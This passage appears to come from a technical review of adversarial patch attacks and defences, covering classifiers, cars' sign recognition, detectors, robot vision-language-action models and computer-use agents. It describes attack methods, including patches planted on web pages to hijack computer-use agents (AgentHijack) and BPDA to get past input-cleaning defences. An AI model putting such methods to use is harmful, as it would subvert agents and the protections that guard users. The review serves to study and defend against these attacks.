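
Brown and colleagues attributed their results to salience. A training picture may contain several things but has only one correct label, so a network has to learn which item stands out most, and an optimised patch can stand out more than any real object. Karmon and colleagues doubted this. They computed which pixels would have to change to restore the right label, and often found that as much change was needed outside the patch as inside it. In some pictures, very little of the change was inside the patch.

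Xiang and colleagues instead studied the intermediate results of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier that turns a picture into a grid of local features, each computed from part of the picture. The network averages these features, and its last layer converts the average into a score for each label. Since that layer is linear, scoring each feature separately and averaging the scores gives the same answer. Each local feature therefore has its own prediction, which they could compare with the final one.

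The receptive field of these features is 483 × 483 pixels, while the input image is only 224 × 224. A field extends 241 pixels from its centre in every direction, so a patch anywhere in the image can in principle influence every local feature. But it influences some features more than others. Xiang and colleagues give the example of five input cells in a row and two layers that each combine three neighbouring cells. The middle cell reaches the output by three routes and each end cell by only one. The difference grows exponentially with more layers, so a patch near the edge of a feature's receptive field may have little effect on that feature.

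In the experiment, a patch covered 3% of each picture. The attack ran 500 steps of PGD at each of five random positions and kept the strongest result. ImageNette, in the table below, is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Share of predictions that were wrong | ImageNet | ImageNette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local predictions, no attack | 59.9% | 15.3% | 27.0% |
| Local predictions, with patch | 84.4% | 56.4% | 67.0% |
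| Final predictions, with patch | 99.9% | 99.1% | 95.5% |

The wide receptive fields explain the increase in wrong local predictions, but they don't fully explain the last row. On ImageNette, nearly 44% of local predictions stayed correct under attack, yet fewer than 1% of final predictions did. On ImageNet, most local predictions were wrong even without a patch, but a network can still classify well if the correct features have higher scores.

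Small patches can also succeed because of the size of the scores they produce. Xiang and colleagues found that patches tend to create extremely large local scores for the wrong label, and an ordinary average doesn't limit how much one score can contribute. Suppose that 39 of 49 local features favour the correct label by 5 points each, and the other 10 favour a wrong label by 20 points each. The wrong label wins by 200 points to 195, although almost four-fifths of the features favour the correct one. PatchGuard, their defence, uses small receptive fields to limit how many features a patch can affect, and checks for abnormally large scores.

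This account fits Brown and colleagues' idea that a patch outweighs everything else in the picture. It is also consistent with LaVAN's gradients, because if the final score is an average, strengthening the evidence for the right label anywhere in the picture helps to restore that label. Gradients outside the patch therefore don't show that the patch contributed little to the mistake.

### A few large pushes or many small ones

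A norm-bounded attack works on the same average differently. Let s₁ to s_n be the lead of a wrong label over the correct one at each of n local features. The final lead is their average. An attack that alters the whole image slightly can raise every lead by a small amount d, which raises the average by d. A patch that raises only k of the leads, each by D, raises the average by

kD/n.

If the patch strongly affects 10 of 49 features, D must be 4.9 times d to have the same effect. The patch attacker has ample room for this, because a pixel inside the patch can change by up to 1, about 32 times the change allowed by an L_∞ budget of 8/255.

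The calculation simplifies what happens in ResNet-50, where a patch affects many features to different degrees. Xiang and colleagues' case study also covers only patches, so the comparison with norm-bounded attacks rests on Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that small changes add up in a nearly linear network. If the comparison holds, a defence that caps or discards extreme local scores can weaken a patch attack, but a norm-bounded attack may produce no extreme scores for it to remove.

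### Changes that are local and small in norm

Some attackers change only one region of the image and also try to keep the change faint. *Regional Image Perturbation Reduces Lp Norms of Adversarial Examples* (Ozbulak, Peck and colleagues, 2020) did this by multiplying each step of an ordinary whole-image attack by a mask. The regions tested were a central square, an outer frame and randomly scattered pixels. They covered about 17%, 28% or 45% of the image, far more than a typical patch.

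One study started with adversarial examples that fooled both the network used to make them and a second network, with 2,000 examples for each of six pairs of networks. When the attack was repeated but could change only a region of each image, 76% of the examples on average still fooled the second network. Confining an attack to a region therefore doesn't make it much less likely to transfer, at least for images on which the unconfined attack had already transferred.

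The effect on the norms is mixed, despite the paper's title. Confining the change to the smallest central square reduced the mean L_2 distance for all six pairs, in one case from 6.79 to 3.54. It increased the mean L_∞ distance for all six, because the attack changed fewer pixels by larger amounts. Even so, 43% of the individual localised examples had a smaller L_∞ distance than their whole-image versions. Position also mattered, as confining the change to the narrowest outer frame increased the mean L_2 distance for four of the six pairs.

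Ozbulak and colleagues conclude that such attacks could undermine defences built for L_p budgets, including certified ones. This can't be right for a valid certificate, which a regional change can defeat only by exceeding the budget. The worry is more reasonable for uncertified defences tested only with whole-image attacks, but Ozbulak and colleagues left tests on defended networks to future work. Their perturbations were also fairly large, with mean L_∞ distances from 0.06 to 0.15 for the smallest central square, compared with RobustBench's ImageNet budget of 4/255 (about 0.016).

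*Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise* (2025) extends the method by applying a mask to three standard attacks, including PGD. These faint regional attacks provide little evidence of how well a norm-bounded defence would work against a sticker, which far exceeds the defence's perturbation budget.

### Tests on commercial cars

Most early physical tests used networks that researchers had trained or downloaded. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, in which printed signs consistently fooled a car's sign recognition under real driving conditions. It was unclear whether the signs would fool other cars.

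In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four cars from leading US brands, from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They reproduced three published sticker attacks meant to hide a sign from the car, including the method of Eykholt and colleagues. Since the cars' software was secret, they optimised the stickers against two publicly available detectors. They tested 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and detector, using stop signs and 25-mile-per-hour signs. For each combination, they made three drives at 5 miles per hour on a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons.

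The stickers never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked every time in the other two, which both involved the stop sign and the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer to unfamiliar networks. A widely used car can therefore be highly vulnerable to a published attack, but an attacker without access to its software can't rely on that.

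Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory for signs is a major reason for the failures. Three of the four cars, after seeing a sign for a single second, remembered it for at least a minute and forgot it only after driving past the place where it had stood. An attacker who wants to hide a sign then has to succeed at every moment of the approach. If the attack works with probability q at each of m independent moments, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is

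q^m,

which is only about 35% for q = 0.9 and m = 10. Making a car see a sign that isn't there becomes easier, because one success is enough. With q = 0.1 and the same ten moments, the chance of at least one success is about 65%. Successive video frames are not really independent, so these figures only illustrate the effect. Using their own measure, Wang and colleagues found that the success rate of some published hiding attacks, which had seemed to be between 50% and 90%, fell to 6.6% or less even with white-box access.

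But memory can't be the whole explanation. The one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and the car that the stickers fooled was one of the three with memory. Differences between the cars' software and the detectors used to make the stickers probably matter too, so the tests don't show how the cars would fare against an attacker who had obtained their software.

### Detectors, robots and computer-use agents

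Undefended object detectors, which find and label the objects in a scene, remain easy to attack when the attacker knows the model. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* tested 11 detectors with patches meant to hide people. Without a defence, their average precision, a score out of 100 that rewards finding people and penalises false alarms, averaged 30.7 under attack and ranged from 4.6 to 65.1. Patches made to look natural were much weaker, with two such methods leaving average scores of 71 and 73, compared with 34 to 44 for three methods that didn't aim to look natural.

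The same study included phone photographs of 30 kinds of printed patch. The detection score rose from about 60 to 85 as the camera moved back to 9 metres, and the patches were also less effective in brighter light. Both results fit the general pattern that an attack weakens when the camera records the patch less faithfully or at a smaller size.

More recently, researchers have attacked vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, observed that earlier patches often worked only on the model they were made for. Their universal patch transferred to other models, tasks and viewpoints, including on physical robots. They attribute the transfer partly to similarities in how the models represent images. A linear map from one model's visual features to another's accounted for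 about 65% of the variation.

*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests a more limited attacker, who sees only the start of a task and has to commit to one fixed patch. Robots still failed significantly more often, both in simulation and in the real world. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) studies the more ambitious goal of using a natural-looking patch to steer the robot towards an action the attacker has chosen.

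A patch can also be three-dimensional. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) optimised the surface of a ball with a radius of 3 centimetres and put it in the workspace of a two-armed robot. They relied on the outputs of the two models they attacked, without access to their gradients. Over 13 simulated tasks, the ball cut average success rates by 31.2% to 39.9%, and in the more complex scenes success fell to about 2%. More than 80% of the effect carried over to a real robot. Yang and colleagues chose tasks that the robots usually completed and used a laboratory set-up with known cameras, so the figures come from a setting that favoured the attacker.

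Patches can also target computer-use agents, AI systems that operate a computer by looking at screenshots. Someone who controls an image on a web page controls only that part of the screenshot, which closely fits the localised threat model, and doesn't have to account for printing or lighting. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) placed patches on web pages they controlled and ran 600 cases against five models. The highest of their three success measures was 84.5%, but end-to-end success, which required a verifiable effect on the agent's environment, was 20.3%. As with the cars, fooling the model often didn't fool the whole system, but a one-in-five success rate may be enough for an attacker who can publish a page that many agents visit.

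## Adversarial training against each attacker

Adversarial training exposes a network to attacks as it learns and trains it to give the right label anyway. All the RobustBench models in Bunzel's collection were trained this way on norm-bounded attacks. To defend against patches such as stickers, someone could reuse one of these models or train a new one on patches. So far, resistance to norm-bounded attacks has mostly not carried over to patches, while training on patches has done much better when the training attacks were strong and varied enough.

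### The min-max objective

Wu and colleagues write the objective as a minimum over a maximum. In slightly changed notation, the defender looks for the weights θ that minimise

E[ max L(f_θ(x'), y) over all x' in S(x) ].

S(x) is the set of images that the attacker may make from x, and E is the average over the training images x and their labels y. The attacker looks for the image in S(x) that maximises the loss, and the defender chooses weights that keep this maximum loss low on average.

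To train against a patch attacker instead of a norm-bounded one, the defender replaces the norm-bounded set in the training objective with the patch set and keeps the rest of the objective the same.

Training approximates the maximum with an attack such as PGD. For each batch of images, the defender runs the attack and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the results. The next batch needs new attacks, because the old ones may no longer work on the adjusted network. With K steps of PGD, each adjustment takes about K + 1 times as much computation as in ordinary training. A weak attack underestimates the maximum, and the network then learns to resist only weak attacks. This problem matters more for patches, because the attack has to find a position as well as pixel values.

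### Norm-trained networks against frames and stickers

Wu and colleagues took networks trained on L_∞ attacks and tested them against Sharif and colleagues' eyeglass frames and Eykholt and colleagues' stop-sign stickers, both simulated on digital images. They also tested randomised smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and returns the most common label. This method can certify robustness to L_2 attacks. The eyeglass and sticker attacks were white-box and untargeted.

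The face recognition network told ten people apart with 98.9% clean accuracy before any defence. The frames covered 6.5% of the pixels. Adversarial training worked with L_∞ budgets of 4/255 and 8/255 but made no progress at 16/255. To reach larger budgets, Wu and colleagues used a curriculum that started at 4/255 and doubled the budget in stages up to 32/255.

The networks that did best against the frames were trained at 8/255 without the curriculum. Their accuracy was below 70% without an attack and fell below 40% under strong attacks. The curriculum networks were better on clean images but much weaker against the frames. Smoothing did worst, with accuracy below 20% under fairly weak attacks and often close to 0 under strong ones.

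The stop-sign test used only 40 images. After 1,000 attack steps, the undefended classifier recognised 10 of the signs (25%), the best L_∞-trained one 17 (42.5%) and the best smoothed one 62.5%. The last figure is an average over five runs because smoothing's results varied from run to run.

#### The same networks under norm-bounded attacks

These failures could mean that the defended networks were weak in general, or that they were strong only against the kind of change they had trained on. To find out which, Wu and colleagues attacked them with 20 steps of PGD under norm budgets. With an L_∞ budget of 8/255, the traffic-sign curriculum network trained up to 16/255 kept 86.8% accuracy, compared with 24.7% for the undefended network. The same curriculum network had recognised 42.5% of the stickered stop signs. On faces, the corresponding curriculum network kept 73.6% accuracy and the undefended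 one 0%.

Smoothing also worked against the attacks it was designed for. At an L_2 distance of 3, the face network with the most noise kept 83.0% accuracy, while the undefended network had 3.2%. The frames allow a far larger change, up to an L_2 distance of about 99 from the original, because they contain about 9,800 colour values.

The control therefore supports Wu and colleagues' conclusion that the attacks are mismatched. It is most convincing for traffic signs, where both tests used the same network. For faces, the control covered only curriculum networks, which were not the networks that did best against the frames.

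#### When norm-bounded training made patches more effective

Wu and colleagues also tried Brown and colleagues' universal patch, at random positions and in several sizes. With a patch on 5% of the face image, the undefended network had 80.7% accuracy. All eight L_∞-trained networks did worse, with accuracies from 21.8% to 57.4%. Some of them were already much less accurate on clean images, but this doesn't explain the whole gap, because one curriculum network had 97.9% accuracy on clean images and 52.5% with the patch.

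At 25% coverage, all eight instead did better than the undefended network, though none reached 20%. On traffic signs, the best L_∞-trained network did better than the undefended one at every patch size, for example by 70.2% to 58.6% at 10% coverage. Norm-bounded training can therefore help or hurt against patches, and its effect on one task poorly predicts its effect on another.

#### Sparse attacks on public CIFAR-10 models

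Wu and colleagues trained all these networks themselves, on small collections of images. In a larger test, reported in *Sparse-PGD*, Zhong and Liu (2024) attacked ten published CIFAR-10 networks that other researchers had trained against L_∞, L_2 or L_1 attacks. Their sparse attack could change any 20 of an image's 1,024 pixels by any amount. They combined white-box searches with a black-box one and counted a network as wrong on an image if any search succeeded.

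| Training attack | Networks | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the 20-pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 93.9% | 0% |
| L_∞ | 4 | 84.6–92.4% | 5.3–6.7% |
| L_2 | 4 | 89.8–95.2% | 4.9–14.1% |
| L_1 | 2 | 76.2–80.7% | 16.8–16.9% |
| Sparse, by Zhong and Liu's method | 2 | 84.5–89.8% | 36.2–61.7% |

L_1 training helped most among the norm-bounded kinds, which is consistent with an L_1 budget allowing large changes to a few pixels, but training against a sparse attack instead at least doubled the robust accuracy. The attacked pixels could be scattered over the picture, so the test doesn't directly measure resistance to a patch, but it shows the same mismatch on the full set of 10,000 test images.

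### ImageNet-Patch

Optimising a new patch for every network takes a lot of computation. For a quicker test, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-Patch*, optimised ten patches in advance to fool three older networks at once, then applied them to 127 published ImageNet models. Each patch was a 50 × 50 pixel square, about 5% of the image, designed to make a model predict one label, such as "banana" or "typewriter keyboard". They pasted each patch onto 5,000 images with random shifts and rotations.

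Pintor and colleagues give detailed results for three adversarially trained ResNet-50s from RobustBench. The patches lowered their accuracy by 13.0, 15.0 and 15.5 percentage points, but made them output the attacker's chosen label in at most 0.5% of cases. Three ordinary networks lost between 19.6 and 28.4 points and output that label in 1.7% to 10.6% of cases.

This looks like partial protection. Across all 127 models, the adversarially trained ones also kept more accuracy than expected from their clean accuracy. But the ordinary networks had different architectures, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training. More training data could also help. The most accurate network in the detailed comparison was trained on far more images than ImageNet contains, and its accuracy fell only 6.4 points, from 83.8% to 77.4%.

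The test also understates the threat, because the patches were made using other networks, whereas an attacker with a model's weights could optimise a patch against that model directly. The three networks used to make the patches gave the attacker's chosen label in 25.6% to 61.0% of cases, but MobileNet, an ordinary undefended network, did so in only 1.7%. A low success rate may therefore reflect poor transfer rather than an effective defence. Pintor and colleagues acknowledge this limit and offer the dataset as a preliminary check before a direct attack.

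### Training on rectangles

Norm-bounded training didn't prepare networks for frames and stickers, so Wu and colleagues trained against the freely placed rectangle from their own threat model. Running PGD at every position and keeping the worst result would be too slow to repeat throughout training.

The rectangular occlusion attack chooses where to place a rectangle before choosing its pixels. It slides a plain grey rectangle over the image, runs the network at each position and keeps the position with the highest loss. PGD then optimises the pixels there. For faces, the search moves the rectangle five pixels at a time but still needs roughly 2,000 runs of the network per image.

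A faster version computes the gradient of the loss on the unaltered image, sums the squared gradient values inside each possible rectangle, and tries the grey rectangle only at the highest-scoring positions, 30 for faces and 10 for signs. Both versions are approximations, because the position where hiding part of the image does the most damage may not be the position where optimised pixels would do the most.

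The rectangles covered about 10% of a face image or 5% of a sign image. The best network trained on them recognised 90.5% of the stickered stop signs under the 1,000-step attack, and the best one trained with the faster search recognised 84%. The stickers were several small rectangles in fixed places, so this attack differed from the one used in training. Wu and colleagues also report good results with other shapes, including a heart that covered 8% of the face.

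The 90.5% is the best result from 16 combinations of rectangle shape, search method and number of PGD steps. The others ranged from 71% to 88.5%, again on 40 signs. All 16 exceeded the best smoothed network's 62.5%, so the improvement doesn't depend on picking the best combination, but its size is uncertain. The best network's clean accuracy over all types of sign also fell, from 98.7% to 92.5%.

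#### Each training method under the other attack

Wu and colleagues also ran the reverse test, using L_∞ attacks on networks trained on rectangles. The table shows the results in both directions. Each row uses one network for signs and one for faces. The norm-bounded attack is 20-step PGD at 8/255, and the universal patch covers 10% of the image.

| Training attack | Signs, L_∞ attack | Signs, stickers | Signs, universal patch | Faces, L_∞ attack | Faces, universal patch |
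|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7% | 25.0% | 58.6% | 0% | 41.2% |
| L_∞, curriculum up to 16/255 | 86.8% | 42.5% | 70.2% | 73.6% | 34.4% |
| Rectangles | 46.9% | 81.5% | 89.3% | 0% | 97.8% |

Each method works best against the kind of attack it trained on. Training on rectangles gives some protection against L_∞ attacks for signs, but none for faces. Under a weaker L_∞ budget of 2/255, the rectangle-trained face networks were less accurate than the undefended one, at 33% to 41% compared with 44%. Wu and colleagues had expected their training to help little against L_∞ attacks, since it assumes that most of the picture stays unchanged.

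#### Larger patches and face masks

Training on rectangles also has limits within the patch threat model. The face network in the table kept 97.2% accuracy when a universal patch covered 15% of the image, 1.5 times the area of its training rectangles. Its accuracy fell to 81.2% at 20% coverage and to 24.2% at 25%.

In *FACESEC* (2021), Tong, Chen and colleagues, including two of Wu's co-authors, retrained five face recognition systems on rectangles and attacked them with eyeglass frames, stickers and face masks. The mask carried a coarse grid of 16 × 8 coloured cells, because cloth can't reproduce fine detail. Mask attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time on four of the five retrained systems.

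The size of the mask is a possible reason, but it can't be the only one. Retraining cut the mask's success rate on the fifth system, FaceNet, from 100% to 24%, yet FaceNet remained much more vulnerable to frames and stickers. The retrained VGGFace system was over 70% accurate against frames and stickers but resisted masks poorly. Tong and colleagues tested one photograph of each of 100 people, so small differences mean little, but these are large. A result for one localised attack on one architecture therefore can't be assumed to hold for other attacks or architectures.

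### Training against optimised positions

Wu and colleagues chose the patch's position before optimising its pixels, whereas Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020) optimised both together in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*. After each gradient step on the pixels, their attack tests moving the patch by two pixels and keeps the move if the loss rises. The full version tests all four directions and picks the one that raises the loss most, while a version that needs less computation tests one direction at random.

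They trained small networks on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, leaving half of each batch clean. The patches were 8 × 8 pixels, or 6.25% of the image, and were kept out of the central 10 × 10 pixels to avoid hiding the object. The test attack used the full position search, with up to 1,000 steps and 33 random starts per image. The table gives accuracies converted from the published error rates.

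| Patches used in training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | Signs, clean | Signs, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 0% | 97.3% | 1.2% |
| Random pixels, random position | 90.9% | 0.1% | 98.0% | 20.1% |
| Optimised pixels, fixed position | 89.9% | 14.9% | 97.9% | 6.1% |
| Optimised pixels, random position | 90.9% | 36.7% | 97.9% | 83.6% |
| Optimised pixels, one move tried per step | 91.3% | 37.2% | 97.6% | 89.6% |
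| Optimised pixels, four moves tried per step | 91.2% | 54.9% | 97.3% | 89.4% |

Covering parts of the training images with random pixels gave almost no protection on CIFAR-10, so the networks had to be trained on optimised patches. A network trained with patches in only one position was easy to fool with patches elsewhere, and on traffic signs it did worse than the one trained with random pixels.

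None of the patch-trained networks lost more than half a percentage point of clean accuracy, far less than Bunzel's averages for norm-bounded training. Rao and colleagues suggest that patched images are so far from clean ones that learning to classify them doesn't interfere with classifying clean images. The ban on covering the centre also matters, because they saw a significant drop in accuracy without it. Wu and colleagues' training with rectangles, which could cover any part of a sign, did reduce clean accuracy.

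The robust accuracies depend heavily on how long the attacker searches. With 50 steps and three starts, the best CIFAR-10 network had 75.6% accuracy instead of 54.9%. For the network trained with random positions, increasing the attack from 100 to 1,000 steps cut accuracy from 81.9% to 42.8%.

#### Image-specific and universal patches

Rao and colleagues object to part of Wu and colleagues' evaluation. Its patch test used universal patches at random positions, and a patch tailored to one image is stronger. The frames and stickers also had fixed positions. High accuracy in those tests therefore doesn't show how the network would perform against an attacker who picks the worst position and pixels for each image.

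The two kinds of patch have different objectives. Write L(z, x) for the loss when patch z is on image x. A universal patch has to be chosen before the image is known, so its greatest average loss can't exceed the average that image-specific patches achieve:

max over z of E[ L(z, x) ] ≤ E[ max over z of L(z, x) ].

A network with low loss against the worst patch for each image must also have low loss against the worst universal patch, so training against image-specific patches should protect against universal ones. Rao and colleagues found that it did on CIFAR-10. Under universal patches aimed at one label, the undefended network had 25.2% accuracy and their best network had 90.9%. That best network had only 54.9% accuracy against image-specific patches, so the choice of test can greatly change the measured robustness.

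#### The cost of searching for a position

Each trial position requires another forward pass (one run of the network from image to label), so trying one direction doubles the attack's forward passes and trying all four multiplies them by five. Rao and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 50 forward passes for every method. Random positions then gave the best CIFAR-10 network, with 64.3% accuracy under the full position search, compared with 37.2% for one trial move and 43.5% for four.

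That network even beat the 54.9% in the table, which came from training with 125 forward passes per attack. On traffic signs, however, one trial move remained best, with 89.6% against 80.0% for random positions. The comparison counts only forward passes, so random placement could use all 50 to improve the pixels, while the four-way search had only ten pixel updates. On CIFAR-10, improving the pixels seems to have helped more than improving the position.

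Zhong and Liu have since found a way to search that takes less computation. Their attack scores every possible position and places patches at the highest-scoring ones. It updates each score using the sum of the gradient over the block at that position, and a single backward pass through the network can supply these sums for all positions. An update may not change which position scores highest, so the attack restarts from random scores when it gets stuck. The method is still an approximation, because the step from scores to positions has no true gradient.

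### Training against universal patches

Universal patches pose a different computational problem, because the most effective patch changes whenever the network's weights do. Strict adversarial training would have to optimise a new patch over many images before every weight update. Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, instead keep a collection of patches and improve it throughout training.

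For each training image, their method draws five patches from a collection of 1,000 and keeps the one that causes the highest loss. It improves this patch with five gradient steps and trains the network on the result. The stored patch Ξ then moves a quarter of the way towards the improved patch ξ:

Ξ ← 0.75 Ξ + 0.25 ξ.

Each stored patch has its own target label and step size, so that the collection doesn't converge on one weakness. The patches start as shrunken training images instead of random noise.

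Metzen and colleagues tested their method on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and images of 64 × 64 pixels, with universal patches covering 14% of the image. They ran four kinds of attack and reported the lowest accuracy across them. This was 2% for an undefended network, 6% for ordinary adversarial training with patches and 53% for their method. On clean images, their method had an accuracy of 59%, four points higher than the undefended network.

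The 6% is consistent with the inequality above, which concerns the true maximum. Ordinary adversarial training used image-specific patches, but they came nowhere near that maximum. Each patch started as random noise and received five steps, with a step size drawn between 0.0001 and 0.1 on a logarithmic scale, so for half of the patches no pixel value could move by more than about 0.016 in total. Rao and colleagues used 25 steps, and their networks did resist universal patches. Metzen and colleagues' stored patches keep their improvements from one batch to the next, so a few small steps at a time can add up to a strong attack.

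An earlier method shows why variety matters. It also carried improvements forward, but with a single patch, and the network learned to resist the patches that its own training tended to produce. Its accuracy was 41% against patches started from random noise and 9% against those started from pieces of real images. Metzen and colleagues' method had a milder form of this problem, and its accuracy fell to 23% when its collection of patches started from noise.

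Zhong and Liu found the same kind of failure with sparse attacks. Two networks trained with an older sparse version of PGD had 56% and 61% accuracy against that attack, but only 2.4% and 4.5% against the combined attack. The attack used in training had the right set of allowed perturbations but searched it too weakly.

Training with the patch collection on Tiny ImageNet took about two days on one graphics processor, only an hour longer than ordinary adversarial training with the same number of attack steps. Non-adversarial training took about 11 hours.

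### Object detectors and stored patches

Training an object detector on patches is harder because each picture may contain many objects, each with its own possible patch positions. Lee, Na and colleagues (2025), in *IPG*, consider it impractical to make new patches at every training step, so they make a varied set beforehand and train on that. This takes less compute than adversarial training, but the attacks stay fixed while the detector changes.

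Incremental patch generation optimises a patch on a random sample of about 550 images rather than all 23,453. It saves the result, draws a new sample and continues from the same patch. This produced 25 patches in 112.55 hours, or about four and a half hours each, while the usual method took 49.40 hours to make one. The incremental patches had an average attack success rate of 60.0%, compared with 66.9% for the usual method.

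Lee and colleagues then trained YOLOv5, a widely used detector, on an equal mix of clean images and images with the patches attached. The success rate of those patches fell from 62.1% to 16.2%, with almost no loss of performance on clean images. When they ran the attack again on the retrained detector, the new patches succeeded 58.8% of the time. They describe this as a significant gain in robustness, but the gain is only 3.3 percentage points against an attacker who can make a new patch.

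Repeating the cycle could in principle close this gap. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) repeated it with YOLOv10. They optimised patches to hide people, retrained the detector on them, made new patches against the retrained detector and continued for five rounds. To separate the effect of the pattern from that of covering part of a person, they measured how much more precision fell with the patches than with plain grey squares.

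In the simplest version, with one new patch per round and none from earlier rounds, optimised patches lowered the score by an average of 0.10 more than grey squares did. The original detector scored 0.59 without patches. The retrained detectors resisted patches made for the original detector, but patches from later rounds did more damage on average than those from the first.

With three new patches per round, the detectors became more robust but partly lost their resistance to the previous round's patches. Keeping all earlier patches in the training set prevented this loss. Newly optimised patches still worked against the detectors, and Bayer and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone is not enough to protect a detector efficiently.

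Their detectors trained for 100 passes through the data against patches that did not change during the round. Metzen and colleagues had better results with patches that kept changing, although on an easier problem. Their task was detecting traffic lights, and the universal patch covered 0.45% of the image. The patch cut an undefended detector's average precision from 0.41 to 0.09, while the best detector trained on an evolving collection of patches still scored 0.38 under attack.

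## Finding and removing the patch before classification

Adversarial training changes the network's weights. A defender can instead leave the network unchanged and clean each image before classifying it. This looks promising against a patch because all the damage is in one block, so a defender who can find the block can remove the attack by covering it. Covering doesn't work against a faint change to the whole image, because it would leave nothing to classify.

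### Masking the most influential region

Hayes (2018), in *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking*, looked for patches in the network's saliency map, which shows how strongly each pixel influences the predicted label. In natural images the influential pixels are fairly scattered, but when a patch determines the label they form a dense cluster around it. The defence selects the pixels above a saliency threshold, fills small holes between them, discards connected regions below a minimum area and blacks out those that remain. Later papers call this method digital watermarking, because Hayes compared a patch to a watermark that has to be removed.

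On VGG-19, a standard ImageNet classifier, the method restored the correct label for 98% of successful targeted attacks when a LaVAN patch covered 2% of the image, but for only 15% when the patch covered a quarter of it. When Hayes instead supplied the patch's location and filled the area in from its surroundings, the method restored 69% at the larger size. Finding the patch therefore seems harder than repairing the damage, although the two versions also filled the region differently.

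Patches from weak attacks were harder to remove than those from strong ones. When the attack stopped as soon as it produced any wrong label, the defence restored only 63% of images with a 2% patch, because the attack left a weaker trace in the saliency map. The defence also lowered VGG-19's clean accuracy from 74.2% to 65.4%.

Hayes then tried to defeat the method by attacking the defended network directly. This stalled because once the patch became influential enough to trigger the mask, its pixels no longer reached the network, and the attacker had no gradient to follow. Spreading out the altered pixels worked better. The defence restored 30% of the labels when the attacker scattered 2% of the pixels over a quarter of the image, and 5% when the attacker scattered them over the whole image. Scattering them over the whole image is a sparse attack, outside the patch threat model. Hayes wrongly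 concluded that an attacker confined to a small region could not get past the defence.

### Damping sharp changes in brightness

Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, used a trace that is visible in the image itself. Optimised patches tend to have abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The defence measures the horizontal and vertical change at each pixel, combines them into one magnitude and rescales the result to a value g(x) between 0 and 1. It then computes

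x̂ = x ⊙ (1 − λg(x)),

where λ sets the strength of the smoothing and λg(x) is capped at 1. With λ = 2.3, the setting in the table below, every pixel with g above about 0.43 becomes black. To protect ordinary edges, the defence divides the image into overlapping blocks of 15 × 15 pixels and applies the formula only in blocks where g averages more than 0.1.

Naseer and colleagues compared this defence with digital watermarking and with several cleaning methods proposed against norm-bounded attacks. Median filtering replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, JPEG compression discards fine detail, total variance minimisation smooths out small variations, and bit-depth reduction rounds colour values to a few levels. They tested the defences on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using 42 × 42 LaVAN patches made for the undefended Inception-v3 network.

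| Cleaning method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with patch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 11.0% |
| Local gradients smoothing | 71.1% | 70.9% |
| Digital watermarking | 52.8% | 67.7% |
| Median filtering | 70.6% | 63.9% |
| JPEG compression, quality 30 | 70.0% | 45.0% |
| Total variance minimisation | 70.2% | 14.5% |
| Bit-depth reduction, 3 bits | 72.8% | 13.4% |

The digital watermarking defence performed better on images with a patch than on clean images. Naseer and colleagues explain that the saliency map of a clean image highlights the object itself, so the defence masks what the network needs to recognise.

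Bit-depth reduction shows why cleaning designed for faint noise can fail against a patch. Three bits allow eight levels, spaced 1/7 apart. An L_∞ change of 8/255 can move a value by at most one level, and only if the value is close to a rounding boundary, as fewer than half of possible values are. A patch pixel can be set to any of the eight levels, so rounding hardly limits the patch.

### Attacks that account for the cleaning step

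A white-box attacker needs the gradient of the whole system, including the cleaning step. Rounding and masking have no useful gradient, which can make a defence look stronger than it is. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner introduced a way round this called backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the real cleaning step T when computing the output, but treats it as having no effect when computing the gradient. In place of the true gradient with respect to x, the attacker uses

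∇_z L(f(z), y) at z = T(x).

This is a good approximation when T(x) is close to x, as it is for JPEG compression. Athalye and his co-authors used such attacks on defences against norm-bounded perturbations, and showed that several kinds of input cleaning had seemed robust only because earlier attacks had not accounted for them.

Naseer and colleagues tested defences against patches made with BPDA. The patches succeeded on 88% of images without a defence, 73% to 83% with the four cleaning methods borrowed from norm-bounded work, 26% with digital watermarking, and 18% with their own defence, local gradients smoothing. Naseer and colleagues took this as evidence that their defence was resistant. But local gradients smoothing can turn a patch pixel black, so its output inside the patch is far from its input. BPDA's approximation, which assumes the two are close, is poor there.

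Chiang and colleagues instead computed the gradient through the smoothing formula. The choice of blocks still had no gradient, but the gradient through the formula was enough for a strong attack. They used BPDA against the digital watermarking defence. They attacked each defence on the network its designers had used, and allowed patches only in the corners of the image, a restriction that makes the attacker weak.

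With a 42 × 42 patch, a network defended by local gradients smoothing had a robust accuracy of 78% against an attack designed without regard to the defence. The same network's accuracy fell to 14% when the attack was designed to account for the defence. For digital watermarking, the same change of attack reduced accuracy from 56% to 13%. With 60 × 60 patches, accuracy against attacks that accounted for the defence fell to 3% for local gradients smoothing and 5% for digital watermarking. Because of these results, Chiang and colleagues developed a certificate instead of another cleaning method.

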